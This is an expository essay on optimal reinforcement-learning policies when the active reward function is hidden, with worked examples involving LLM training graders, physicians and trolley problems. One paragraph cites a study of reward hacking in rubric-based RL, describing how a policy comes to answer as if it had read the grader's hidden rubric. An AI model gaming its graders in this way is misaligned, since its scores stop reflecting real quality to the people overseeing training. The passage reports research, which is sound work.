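# Optimal Behavior When the Agent Cannot Observe Which Reward Function Is Active

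## The setting: several possible rewards and no label

Reinforcement learning improves an agent's behavior by scoring its actions. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. The scores come from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state and action and so defines what counts as doing well. Most textbook problems have one reward function, but some problems have several, with only one of them active at any moment, and the agent has to act without knowing which.

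Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, illustrate the difficulty with a physician who does not know a patient's illness. The right treatment depends on the illness, so the physician prescribes based on a belief about what it is. If the medicine fails, the patient returns a week later with the same illness and the physician tries a different medicine. They suspect that most problems people want to solve with reinforcement learning are similar, in that the true reward cannot be observed and the reward function in the code is someone's imperfect belief about the goal.

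This problem arises routinely in training large language models. The reward in a given episode comes from a grader, which can be a test suite, a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings), a rubric or a person. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage with more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. Some of the graders are fixed rules, some are language models that compare an answer with a reference answer, and some are reward models that need no reference. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage that mixes many environments in one run and routes each sample to the verifier or reward model for its environment. The same parameters are therefore trained on scores that mean different things from one sample to the next.

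### States, policies and occupancy

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing: it turns what the agent has observed so far into a probability for each action. A Markovian policy uses the current state and nothing else. An episode is one run from a starting state, and its discounted return is

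$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Chance enters through both the policy and the world, so the usual yardstick for a policy is its expected return, $J_R(\pi)$.

The occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, explain it with a world that has one state and two actions, one that loops back to the state and one that ends the episode. Take a policy that loops twice and then stops, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Its occupancy is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ for looping and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for stopping. If looping pays 1 and stopping pays 5, the return is $1.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 5 = 5.95$, exactly what one gets by adding up the discounted rewards in order.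 In general

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a)=\langle R,d^\pi\rangle .$$

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, write the return in this form, as an inner product of reward and occupancy. The form is useful because it separates scoring from behavior. The occupancy $d^\pi$ captures how the agent acts and how the world responds, while $R$ defines what counts as success. The return is linear in each.

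If episodes never end, the entries of $d^\pi$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales them to add up to one, which turns them into relative frequencies without changing the ranking of policies. It also describes the set of all achievable occupancies as a convex polytope (a flat-sided shape) when states and actions are finite, so any weighted average of two achievable occupancies is also achievable.

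Laroche and colleagues' main theorem is that for every policy with memory, there is a Markovian policy with the same occupancy, at least when $\gamma$ is below 1. In the looping world, this Markovian policy loops with probability $1.9/2.71$, about 0.70. Its episodes vary in length, unlike those of the original policy, but its occupancies are still 1.9 and 0.81. Since expected return depends only on occupancy, remembering the past doesn't help an agent in an MDP with one known reward function, but remembering past rewards can help a great deal when there are several possible reward functions.

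### The hidden label

Now suppose there are $M$ reward functions, $R_1,\dots,R_M$. The hidden label $z$ identifies the active one, and the mixture weight $w_z$ is the probability of label $z$. The states, actions and transition rule are the same under every label, so $z$ affects only the reward. Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, study this model with a new label drawn at the start of every episode. One of their motivating cases is a website whose visitors want different things. The physician example fits this model less well, because an illness also affects how the patient's condition changes.

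The algebra is the same whether the mixture weights are frequencies or degrees of belief. They are frequencies when a training run sends a fixed share of its prompts to each grader. They are degrees of belief when a physician assigns probabilities to the illnesses a patient might have, although the patient has only one.

A small example has two graders and one decision. Grader A is active with probability 0.6 and grader B with probability 0.4. The agent picks one of three actions, and the episode ends.

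| Action | Reward if grader A is active (probability 0.6) | Reward if grader B is active (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialize for A | 10 | 0 |
| Specialize for B | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 |

For example, a coding assistant's work might go either to a test suite (A) or to a reader who rates clarity (B). The assistant can write cryptic code that passes every test, failing code with a clear explanation, or something decent on both counts. Because the task has a single step, the occupancy measure is the policy's probability for each action. If those probabilities are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ in the order of the table, the expected return is $10p_1+7p_3$ under grader A and $10p_2+7p_3$ under grader B.

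### What the agent can find out

People use "the agent doesn't know its reward function" to describe three situations that require different mathematics. The situations differ in whether the agent's behavior can vary with $z$.

In the simplest case, the agent receives no information about the label $z$ before or during the episode. It therefore behaves the same way under every label, so a single occupancy measure $d^\pi$ covers all of them. The expected return under label $z$ is $\langle R_z,d^\pi\rangle$, where only $R_z$ depends on the label. The two-grader example fits this case because the score arrives after the agent has made all its decisions. Another example is a physician who can prescribe only once and has no symptoms to guide the choice.

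An agent that observes its rewards while it is still acting can use early rewards as evidence about $z$. Its policy can react to them, and the occupancy measure then depends on the label. For example, a physician at the second visit knows that the first medicine failed. Kwon and colleagues study this situation and point out that the average reward is then not enough to find the best policy, which depends on the sequence of earlier rewards. In *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) note that a very long episode can let an agent identify the label if the reward functions differ enough, but a course of medical treatment or a visit to a website may end too soon for that.

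An experiment in *Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) shows how much information rewards alone can carry. The experiment trained policies whose only input was the history of rewards and actions. They reached 95% of the performance of state-observing policies in a simple navigation task, 70% in car racing and 66% in balancing a pole. There was a single reward function throughout, so the policies had to infer their state from the rewards, not a hidden label. The method also needs dense rewards, meaning rewards that are informative almost everywhere. If a reward arrives only at the goal, such a policy has nothing to guide its actions for most of the episode.

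The input may instead reveal the label. In the Nemotron run, a programming-contest problem goes to a grader that compiles the C++ answer, runs it against tests, and returns a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. An open-ended chat request is more likely to go to a reward model. A language model can often tell these two kinds of prompt apart. If the input fully determines $z$, the label is part of the state and the problem is an ordinary MDP.

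Most real prompts fall somewhere in between, revealing the kind of grader but not its details. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example. The policy receives only a technical question, while the judge, a separate language model, also receives the answer, a source passage, and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy can infer a good deal from the question about what a sensible rubric would contain, but much less about the weights. Each question has one fixed rubric, so the label would not be hidden from a policy that had memorized the pairing, but the policy has to guess the rubric for a new question.

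### The optimizer gets the reward, the policy does not

Training can use a reward without showing it to the model. For each question, Bhattarai and colleagues sample 32 answers from the policy, and the judge scores them all against the same rubric. The training code subtracts the average of the other 31 scores from each score and divides the result by the spread of the group. It then updates the parameters to make answers with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable. The reward multiplies a change of parameters and is never text that the model reads. Each episode is also a single reply, so there is no later action that the reward could inform.

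The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes the same loop from the model's side. The model acts, the episode ends, and the next one begins with slightly different parameters and no memory of the last. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, draws the broader conclusion that in this kind of training, reward shapes the network but need not be what the trained policy pursues. Whether trained agents do pursue reward is an empirical question that an argument about the mechanics of training cannot settle. The hidden-label problem depends only on the weaker claim that reward is an input to the optimizer and usually not to the policy.

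A training process can even use the label without showing it to the policy. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, which estimates how well an episode is going to make the policy's updates less noisy. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) proves that the critic can use information about the hidden state that the policy lacks without biasing those updates. A trainer could therefore give $z$ to the critic in every episode, and the policy would still have to act without it.

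Over many episodes, the policy learns what its graders tend to reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measure something close to this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. During training, their policy received only the user's message, while the verifier also received a rubric written for that message. At intervals, they added the rubric to the policy's instructions, sampled answers, and compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. With a strong verifier, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training, but with a weak one it stopped shrinking or grew again partway through. The most likely explanation is that a policy trained with a strong verifier learns what rubrics for such messages usually require, and so answers somewhat as if it had read the rubric. The message is still its only evidence about the details of the current episode's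 rubric.

A language model can have expectations about the reward even when its input omits it, because its earlier training data often includes text about graders and tests. A coding agent that can run tests in its own workspace may also observe something very close to its score halfway through an episode, which puts it in the same position as the physician at the second visit.

### How often the label changes

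The label might change at every step, once per episode, or never after a single initial draw. For expected return the timing makes no difference, as long as nobody learns anything about $z$. Write $z_t$ for the label at step $t$. The expected reward at that step is

$$\sum_{s,a}P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\sum_z P(z_t=z\mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\,R_z(s,a).$$

The transition rule ignores the label and the policy has no information about it, so the state and action at step $t$ give no evidence about $z_t$, and the probability that $z_t = z$ given that state and action is $w_z$. Summing the discounted expected rewards over all steps gives $\sum_z w_z\langle R_z,d^\pi\rangle$. This sum does not depend on how the labels at different steps are related, so they may be independent or all the same. Laroche and colleagues prove the version with a fresh random reward at every step, where the return depends on the reward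 only through its mean, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves the version where one uncertain reward function holds for the whole episode.

How often the label is drawn affects the spread of outcomes, even when the expected total stays the same. Suppose the reward at each step is 1 under one label and 0 under the other, the labels are equally likely, and an episode has 100 undiscounted steps. The expected total is 50 however often the label is drawn. With a new draw at each step, the total will usually be between 40 and 60. With one draw for the whole episode, it is either 0 or 100. An agent that cares only about expected return is indifferent between the two, but a cautious agent would prefer a new draw at each step.

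The assumption that nothing is learned about which reward is active must hold for training as well as for the policy. If a single grader scores every episode of a training run, the optimizer will fit the parameters to that grader, even if the policy never reads the label. For a trained policy, the label is really hidden when it varies between episodes and the prompt does not reveal it. A fixed label suits a planner who must choose a policy before any feedback arrives and who weights the possible rewards by how likely each is believed to be active.

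Once the agent observes rewards, it matters when the label is drawn. Past rewards help the agent infer the next label if the label persists, but not if it is drawn anew at every step with known weights. The physician can learn from a failed medicine because the patient returns with the same illness. If the physician saw a different patient every week, last week's failure might help in estimating how common each illness is, but would otherwise give no information about this week's illness.

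## Why the best policy maximizes the average reward

An agent that gets no information about which reward function is active and cares only about expected return can replace the reward functions with their average and solve an ordinary decision problem. This follows directly because the return is an inner product of reward and occupancy.

### From many rewards to one

The expected return of a policy $\pi$ under label $z$ is $\langle R_z,d^\pi\rangle$. Averaging over the labels gives

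$$\sum_z w_z\sum_{s,a}R_z(s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\Big(\sum_z w_zR_z(s,a)\Big)d^\pi(s,a)=\langle\bar R,d^\pi\rangle,$$

where $\bar R(s,a)=\sum_z w_zR_z(s,a)$ is the mean reward. The first equality only changes the order of the sums, which is possible because $d^\pi$ does not depend on $z$. The right-hand side is the return of the same policy in an ordinary MDP whose reward function is $\bar R$. Since the equality holds for every policy, the two problems rank all policies identically and have the same best ones. The mean reward is a reward function like any other, even if no grader ever gives the scores it contains.

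Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this result while working on a different problem. They wanted a program to watch an expert and infer the reward function that the expert is maximizing. Behavior rarely settles the matter. In one of their examples, three quite different reward functions explain the same actions, so the program ends up with a probability for each candidate. To choose a policy under this uncertainty, they write its values from all starting states as

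$$V^\pi=(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R,$$

where $T^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$. The matrix does not involve $R$, so each value is linear in the reward and its expectation depends only on the expected reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value from every starting state. In practice, the program can average a sample of plausible reward functions and plan once. The weights here are the probabilities that remain after watching the expert. Evidence that arrives before the agent acts changes the weights, but the theorem still applies.

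Their theorem also makes a stronger claim, which is false. It concerns the shortfall in each state, meaning the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value. It combines the shortfalls across states with a $p$-norm and states that the mean-reward policy minimizes the expected result for every $p$. With $p=1$ the norm is a plain sum, and linearity is enough. Larger values of $p$ can favor a different policy. Take two unconnected states, two equally likely labels and these shortfalls:

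| State and action | Shortfall under label A | Shortfall under label B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, action x | 0 | 10 |
| State 1, action y | 11 | 0 |
| State 2, action x | 0 | 11 |
| State 2, action y | 10 | 0 |

The mean reward favors x in state 1 and y in state 2, with an average shortfall of 5 in each state. Under this policy, the larger of the two shortfalls is 10 whether the label is A or B. Choosing x in both states makes the larger shortfall 0 under A and 11 under B, which averages 5.5. A planner who cares about the larger shortfall would therefore prefer to choose x in both states, so that the losses occur under the same label. The result about expected return still holds.

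*Supervised Reward Inference* extends the result to infinitely many possible reward functions and continuous state spaces. The proof assumes that returns are bounded, which justifies swapping the order of two averages. The paper applies the result to a network that predicts rewards from someone's behavior. The network learns by minimizing squared error, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean. When the behavior leaves the reward function uncertain, an ideally trained network therefore outputs the mean reward, which is what an agent should maximize.

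The same proof bounds the loss from optimizing an estimate of the mean reward. If the estimate is within $\delta$ of the mean reward everywhere, the optimal policy for the estimate loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, for example, the loss is at most 2.

### A fixed rule is enough

In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy takes one fixed action in each state. An action's value in a state is its immediate mean reward plus the best discounted mean reward that can follow. Choosing actions at random earns a weighted average of their values, which can't exceed the largest, so randomizing never helps, though it does no harm among actions tied for best. The best action is also the same on every visit to the state, because the agent learns nothing about the label between visits.

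This is a problem for people who want varied behavior. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) note that ordinary training over a distribution of reward functions often collapses a policy to average, unspecialized behavior. They get diversity by replacing expected return with a nonlinear objective. The theorem also doesn't apply to problems with entropy bonuses, which reward randomness, or KL penalties, which penalize departures from a reference policy.

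Maximizing the average reward can produce either a compromise between the reward functions or an action that is best for only one of them. Suppose a robot must stop somewhere on a line between 0 and 1. Each grader gives its highest score at a target point, which is 0 for grader A, active with probability 0.6, and 1 for grader B, active otherwise. If each grader subtracts the squared distance from its target, the best stopping point is 0.4, the weighted average of the targets. If each subtracts the plain distance, the best point is 0, and B's target has no influence. The robot maximizes the average score in both cases, but how the scores fall with distance determines whether the best action is a compromise.

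### The two-grader example

In the example with the test suite (A) and the reader who rates clarity (B), the mean rewards are

- specialize for A: $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$
- specialize for B: $0.6\times0+0.4\times10=4$
- compromise: $0.6\times7+0.4\times7=7$

If $w$ is the probability that A is active, specializing for A has a mean reward of $10w$, specializing for the other grader has a mean reward of $10(1-w)$, and compromising has a mean reward of 7. Compromising is therefore the best policy when $w$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, even though it is not the highest-scoring action under either grader. The agent needs only a rough idea of the probabilities to know whether $w$ is in that range. Outside it, the agent should specialize for the likelier grader.

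Philosophers know this pattern from a case Frank Jackson published in 1991. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through it with numbers. A physician can treat a minor skin complaint with a drug that will relieve it but not cure it. Of two other drugs, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the physician can't tell which is which. If a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, each of the two uncertain drugs has an expected value of 0 and the safe one has 90. The physician should prescribe the safe drug, even though it is certain not to be the best of the three. Choosing whatever is most likely to be best would give the wrong answer here, as it would in the two-grader example.

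A gridworld in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) has a similar compromise. A runaway trolley is heading for a group of people, say five. The agent can push a large man in front of it, divert it toward two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian score is minus the number of people harmed, so it is −1 for pushing, −2 for diverting and −5 for doing nothing. The deontological score includes only harm that the agent causes, with the largest penalty for pushing. It is −4 for pushing, −1 for diverting and 0 for doing nothing. Pushing is therefore best under utilitarianism, and doing nothing is best under deontology. If the two scores share a unit, diverting has the highest average whenever the probability given to utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75.

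An agent that can't see which grader is active gains nothing by switching between specialties. In the coding example, splitting episodes equally between the two specialties gives an average reward of 5. Matching the probabilities, by specializing for A in 60% of episodes and for B in 40%, gives $0.6\times6+0.4\times4=5.2$. Both averages are lower than the reward for compromising or for always specializing for A. If compromising gave only 4 under each grader, the best policy would be to specialize for A every time rather than switch. Switching helps when it follows the label, but an agent that can't see the label will often write cryptic code for the reader and clear but failing code for the test suite.

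### Weights act together with scale

The mean reward depends on each grader's scores only through the product $w_zR_z$. Multiplying a grader's scores by ten therefore has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying its weight by ten relative to the others. Suppose B's scores run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. The mean rewards become 6 for specializing for A, 40 for specializing for B and $0.6\times7+0.4\times70=32.2$ for the compromise. The best policy is now to specialize for B, even though B is still the less likely grader. Cutting A's probability from 0.6 to about 0.13 and leaving the scores alone would change the best policy in the same way.

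The zero point of a scale matters less. If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to every score from one grader changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But if the agent can end an episode early, adding a positive constant at every step gives it a reason to continue.

When there is a single known reward function, its units don't matter, since multiplying all its scores by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Boutilier (2003) pointed out that units do matter when averaging over several possible utility functions, because the decision then depends on how each function is represented. Ecoffet and Lehman give an extreme example in which one moral theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". The second theory's numbers are a million times larger for no moral reason, so it gets nearly all the influence when the values are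 added.

Mixture weights alone therefore don't determine how much each grader influences the policy. A training run can send 60% of its prompts to the test suite and still mostly reward clarity if the clarity scores vary over a much wider range. Some training methods rescale rewards, which changes the effective weights again.

### Graders without a common unit

A deeper objection is that there may be no correct scale. If a test suite counts passed tests and a reader rates clarity, we can't work out from the two scores how many passed tests a point of clarity is worth. Ecoffet and Lehman think that utilitarianism and deontology may be incomparable in this sense. Decision theory has long faced this problem too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that can't be measured against each other among four major challenges to maximizing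 expected utility.

Ecoffet and Lehman respond with a principle they call proportional say, which holds that a theory's influence should depend on its probability, not on the size of its valuations. One of their methods, variance voting, rescales each theory's valuations of the available actions to have the same variance and then weights them by probability, so multiplying one theory's valuations by ten has no effect. But they also show that, once the variances settle, the method is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum in which each theory's weight is its probability divided by the spread of its valuations. The method therefore still implies an exchange rate between the theories, which now depends on those spreads.

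The spread depends on which actions are available. In one experiment, the agent had an extra option that would harm a great many people and was the worst action under both theories. Adding this option often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, because it widened the spread of the utilitarian values more than that of the deontological ones. The other method, a voting game in which each theory has an equal budget of votes, did not have this problem. In its standard form, however, it almost never chose the compromise in the three-way trolley problem.

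The usual reply to the objection is that the agent has to do something, and its choice implies an exchange rate. In the coding example with its original probabilities, compromising is the best policy only if one point from B is worth between about 0.64 and 3.5 points from A. Someone who deploys the compromising assistant acts as though the rate lies in that range, even if they have never thought about it.

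Trading A against B at inconsistent rates is also wasteful. Suppose an agent gives up 2 expected points from A to gain 2 from B in one situation, but declines to give up 2 from A to gain 10 from B in another, equally common one. Reversing both choices would raise its expected score from B without changing its expected score from A. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi generalizes this point. It shows that if a society follows expected utility theory and always prefers an option that is better for every person, its choices maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. Replacing the people with graders gives the mean reward again, though the theorem does not specify the weights.

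I find it hard to see how someone designing a training run could escape this reply, but it shows only that a policy which wastes nothing behaves as if there were an exchange rate, not that any rate is correct. A person who thinks tests and clarity are incomparable can accept the arithmetic and still call the chosen rate arbitrary. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest making it less arbitrary by asking people what the agent should do in a range of situations and inferring a common scale from their answers.

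### What it would be worth to know the label

An agent that knew the label before acting could specialize correctly every time. It would earn 10 in the coding example, whichever grader was active, while the best policy without the label earns 7. The difference is the value of perfect information:

$$\sum_z w_z\max_\pi\langle R_z,d^\pi\rangle-\max_\pi\langle\bar R,d^\pi\rangle=10-7=3.$$

The two terms differ only in whether the agent picks its policy before or after learning $z$. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) traces the value of information to Howard (1966), who defined it as the reward a decision maker would give up to have the uncertainty resolved, for instance by a clairvoyant. This value is never negative, since an informed agent can always ignore what it knows. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes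 the corresponding fact that optimal value is sublinear in the reward function, so the best return for a sum of rewards is at most the sum of the best returns for each.

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that this value is also an upper bound on the worth of gathering any information about the uncertainty. If the coding assistant could ask who will judge its work, the answer would be worth at most 3 points. If the delay and annoyance of asking would subtract 4 points, the assistant should write the compromise without asking.

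The value of knowing the label depends on how uncertain the label is and how good the compromise is. It stays at 3 while A's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, then shrinks as one grader becomes more likely. At a probability of 0.9, always specializing for A earns 9, so the label is worth only 1. Without the compromise, the label would be worth 4 at the original probabilities, because the best policy without the label would earn 6. Removing the compromise has a larger effect in Jackson's case, where learning which drug is the cure is worth 10 if the safe drug is available and 100 if it is not.

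If the same policy is best under every label, knowing the label doesn't help the agent, even if the scores differ greatly between labels. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies this idea to a setting where the agent incurs a penalty each time it observes a reward. The paper estimates how much knowing a reward would help by comparing an agent that knows it with one that plans using its expected value. If the agent will pass through a state whatever it does, learning the reward there can't change its route, so it shouldn't accept the penalty for observing it.

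## When clues or changed dynamics break the simple average

The averaging proof works only if neither the policy nor the transitions depend on the hidden label that determines which reward function is active. The first condition can fail if the agent gets a clue about the label, because its behavior can then vary with the label. The second fails if the label affects the transitions as well as the reward. Even when both conditions hold, an agent can get the mean reward wrong by estimating it from the records of someone who knew the label.

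### A clue before the agent acts

Suppose the agent sees an observation $x$ before it acts, and $x$ is correlated with the label. The averaging proof then applies separately to the episodes with each $x$, so the agent should maximize the conditional mean reward

$$\bar R_x(s,a)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,R_z(s,a).$$

In the coding example, where the test suite (A) has probability 0.6 and the clarity reader (B) has 0.4, suppose the prompt contains a cue that points to the right grader 90% of the time. The cue points to A in $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58$ of episodes and to B in the other 0.42. Bayes' rule gives

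$$P(A\mid\text{cue points to A})=\frac{0.54}{0.58}\approx0.93,\qquad P(B\mid\text{cue points to B})=\frac{0.36}{0.42}\approx0.86 .$$

Specializing for a grader beats the compromise when that grader's probability is above 0.7, so the assistant should follow the cue in both cases. It then earns 10 whenever the cue is right, which averages out to 9. The cue therefore adds 2 of the 3 points that knowing the label would add.

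Less accurate cues lose their value quickly:

| Accuracy of the cue | P(A) if it points to A | P(B) if it points to B | Best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.86 | Follow the cue | 9 |
| 70% | 0.78 | 0.61 | Specialize for A if the cue points to A, otherwise compromise | 7.42 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.50 | Always compromise | 7 |

The 60% cue is real evidence about the grader, but it's worth nothing here because it never changes the best action.

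Kirschner and Krause (2019) study a learning version of this problem in *Stochastic Bandits with Context Distributions*. A bandit problem repeats a one-step decision over many rounds. In theirs, the reward depends on the action and on a hidden context, such as tomorrow's weather. The learner sees only a probability distribution over contexts, such as a forecast. They compare the learner with an agent that knows the reward function and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the forecast.

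They also explain why a comparison with an agent that sees the context would be unfair. Suppose the context is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. One action gives a reward of 1 if the context is 1, and the other gives a reward of 1 if it is 0. An agent that sees the context gets 1 every round, while an agent that doesn't can average no more than 0.6, so the gap stays at least 0.4 per round however much the agent learns. Against the fairer standard, the total loss of their algorithm over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, so the loss per round shrinks toward zero. The algorithm describes each action by its features averaged over the forecast. The actual reward comes from one particular context, but its difference from the reward predicted by the averaged features is zero on average, so it only adds noise.

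The agent also has to know how reliable its clue is, and training can mislead it about that. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice it can read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so training favors the map. If it reads only 90% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek.

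The map always shows where the otters are, but a robot with limited training can't be sure what a new map means. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a hidden-label problem whose label is one of the possible worlds consistent with the training data. They prove that a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return in testing if the probabilities assigned to the possible worlds are right. A coding assistant that memorized which training prompts went to which grader could make the zookeeper's mistake by specializing on new prompts where its guess about the grader is too weak to justify it.

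### Rewards that arrive during the episode

Suppose the coding assistant now does two tasks in a row for the same grader and sees the first score before starting the second. The mean reward still favors compromising, which earns 7 on each task. But a compromise scores 7 under both graders, so the assistant learns nothing from it. If it specializes for A on the first task, it expects only 6, but a score of 10 or 0 reveals the grader, and it can then earn 10 on the second task. Its expected total is 16 instead of 14. It gives up one point on the first task to gain three on the second, a trade that the mean reward can't represent.

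Two problems can have the same mean rewards and still require different behavior. Suppose two slot machines each pay 1 with an average probability of 0.5, and there are two equally likely labels. If the machines are alike, both pay with probability 0.9 under one label and 0.1 under the other. If they are opposites, one pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the label determines which. After a loss, staying at the same machine wins the next round with probability 0.18 in both cases. Switching also wins with probability 0.18 if the machines are alike, but with probability 0.82 if they are opposites.

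An agent that has to learn the reward functions therefore needs to know how rewards at different places go together. This is the main idea in the 2021 paper by Kwon and colleagues on reward-mixing MDPs, their name for MDPs with a hidden label. They consider two equally likely reward functions and rewards of 0 or 1. Write $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ for the probability of a reward at state-action pair $x$ under each label, $p_+(x)$ for their average and $p_-(x)$ for half their difference. Then for two pairs $x$ and $y$ in the same episode,

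$$\mathbb E[r_x r_y]-p_+(x)\,p_+(y)=p_-(x)\,p_-(y).$$

For the slot machines, the right side is $0.4\times0.4=0.16$ if they are alike and $-0.16$ if they are opposites. From these products for enough pairs, the learner can work out the two reward functions, but not which to call the first.

An agent may be unable to visit some pairs of places in the same episode, so it can't measure how their rewards are related. Kwon and colleagues prove that the agent can still find a good policy. Roughly speaking, a relationship matters to the extent that some policy can visit both places, and their algorithm collects more data on pairs that are easier to reach together. It finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best after a number of episodes that grows like $N^2$ times a polynomial in $H$ and $1/\epsilon$, where $N$ is the number of places (state-action pairs) and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.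 The $N^2$ factor comes from having to learn about pairs of places. Kwon and colleagues also prove that some problems require on the order of $N^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

With more than two reward functions, relationships between pairs of rewards are no longer enough. In their 2022 follow-up, Kwon and colleagues allow any number $M$ of reward functions with unknown mixture weights, and use relationships among up to $2M-1$ rewards at a time. The number of episodes needed grows at most like $N^{\min(2M-1,\,H)}/\epsilon^2$, where $N$ is the number of state-action pairs, leaving out factors that depend on $M$ and $H$. With 50 state-action pairs, three reward functions and episodes of at least five steps, $N^{\min(2M-1,\,H)}$ is already over 300 million. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because they also prove a lower bound whose exponent grows like $\sqrt M$. These bounds are for the worst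 case. The exponent in the upper bound falls to the order of $\log M$ if each reward function always gives the same reward for the same state and action.

Ghosh and colleagues show how an agent can fail on new inputs when training ignores the value of feedback. Their agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its name until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. On the training pictures, the best policy is to name the item correctly at once, so a standard algorithm learns one fixed answer for each picture. When that answer is wrong on a new picture, the policy keeps repeating it. Two variants did just as well on the training pictures and better on new ones. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the remaining answers from most to least likely.

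In general, an agent that gets evidence as it acts should track its belief, the current probability of each label, and choose actions based on both the state and the belief. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, illustrate how beliefs update with a deck of three cards in which either card 1 or card 2 appears twice. If a player thinks card 2 is the duplicate with probability 3/4, drawing card 2 raises that to 6/7, and drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5. Planning over all possible beliefs is hard, but it is easier when the label stays fixed than in general problems with hidden states, because the agent's uncertainty never increases on average. Bordais and Raskin can approximate the best achievable probability of success to any precision for the long-run goals they study, whereas most such questions are undecidable for general problems with hidden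 states.

### A label that changes the transitions

So far the label has affected only the reward, but a label such as an illness also affects the transitions. Averaging the transition probabilities in the same way as the rewards can give the wrong answer, even if the reward function is known.

Suppose a patient has illness X or illness Y with equal probability, and the physician can choose surgery or a drug. Surgery cures 40% of patients with either illness. The drug requires two doses. The first can improve the patient's condition, and the second can cure a patient who has improved. Both doses always work for illness X and never for illness Y. The reward is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise.

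The drug cures half of all patients, so it is the better choice. In the averaged model, each dose works with probability 0.5, so the drug appears to cure only $0.5\times0.5=25\%$ of patients, and the physician would choose surgery. The averaged model treats the two doses as independent when they succeed or fail together. It can also overestimate the cure rate. If either dose alone were enough, the model would predict 75%, but the true rate would still be 50%.

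The earlier formula $V^\pi=(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$ shows why averaging works for rewards but generally not for transitions. The value is linear in $R$, but it depends on powers of the transition matrix $T^\pi$, and the average of a matrix's powers is generally not the same as the powers of the average matrix.

Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021), in *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, study the case where the averaging shortcut is unavailable. Their motivation is that published models of cardiovascular risk differ, so a treatment policy based on one may do badly if another is right. A multi-model MDP has several models, each with its own transitions, rewards and weight. The goal is to find the single policy with the highest weighted average return across the models.

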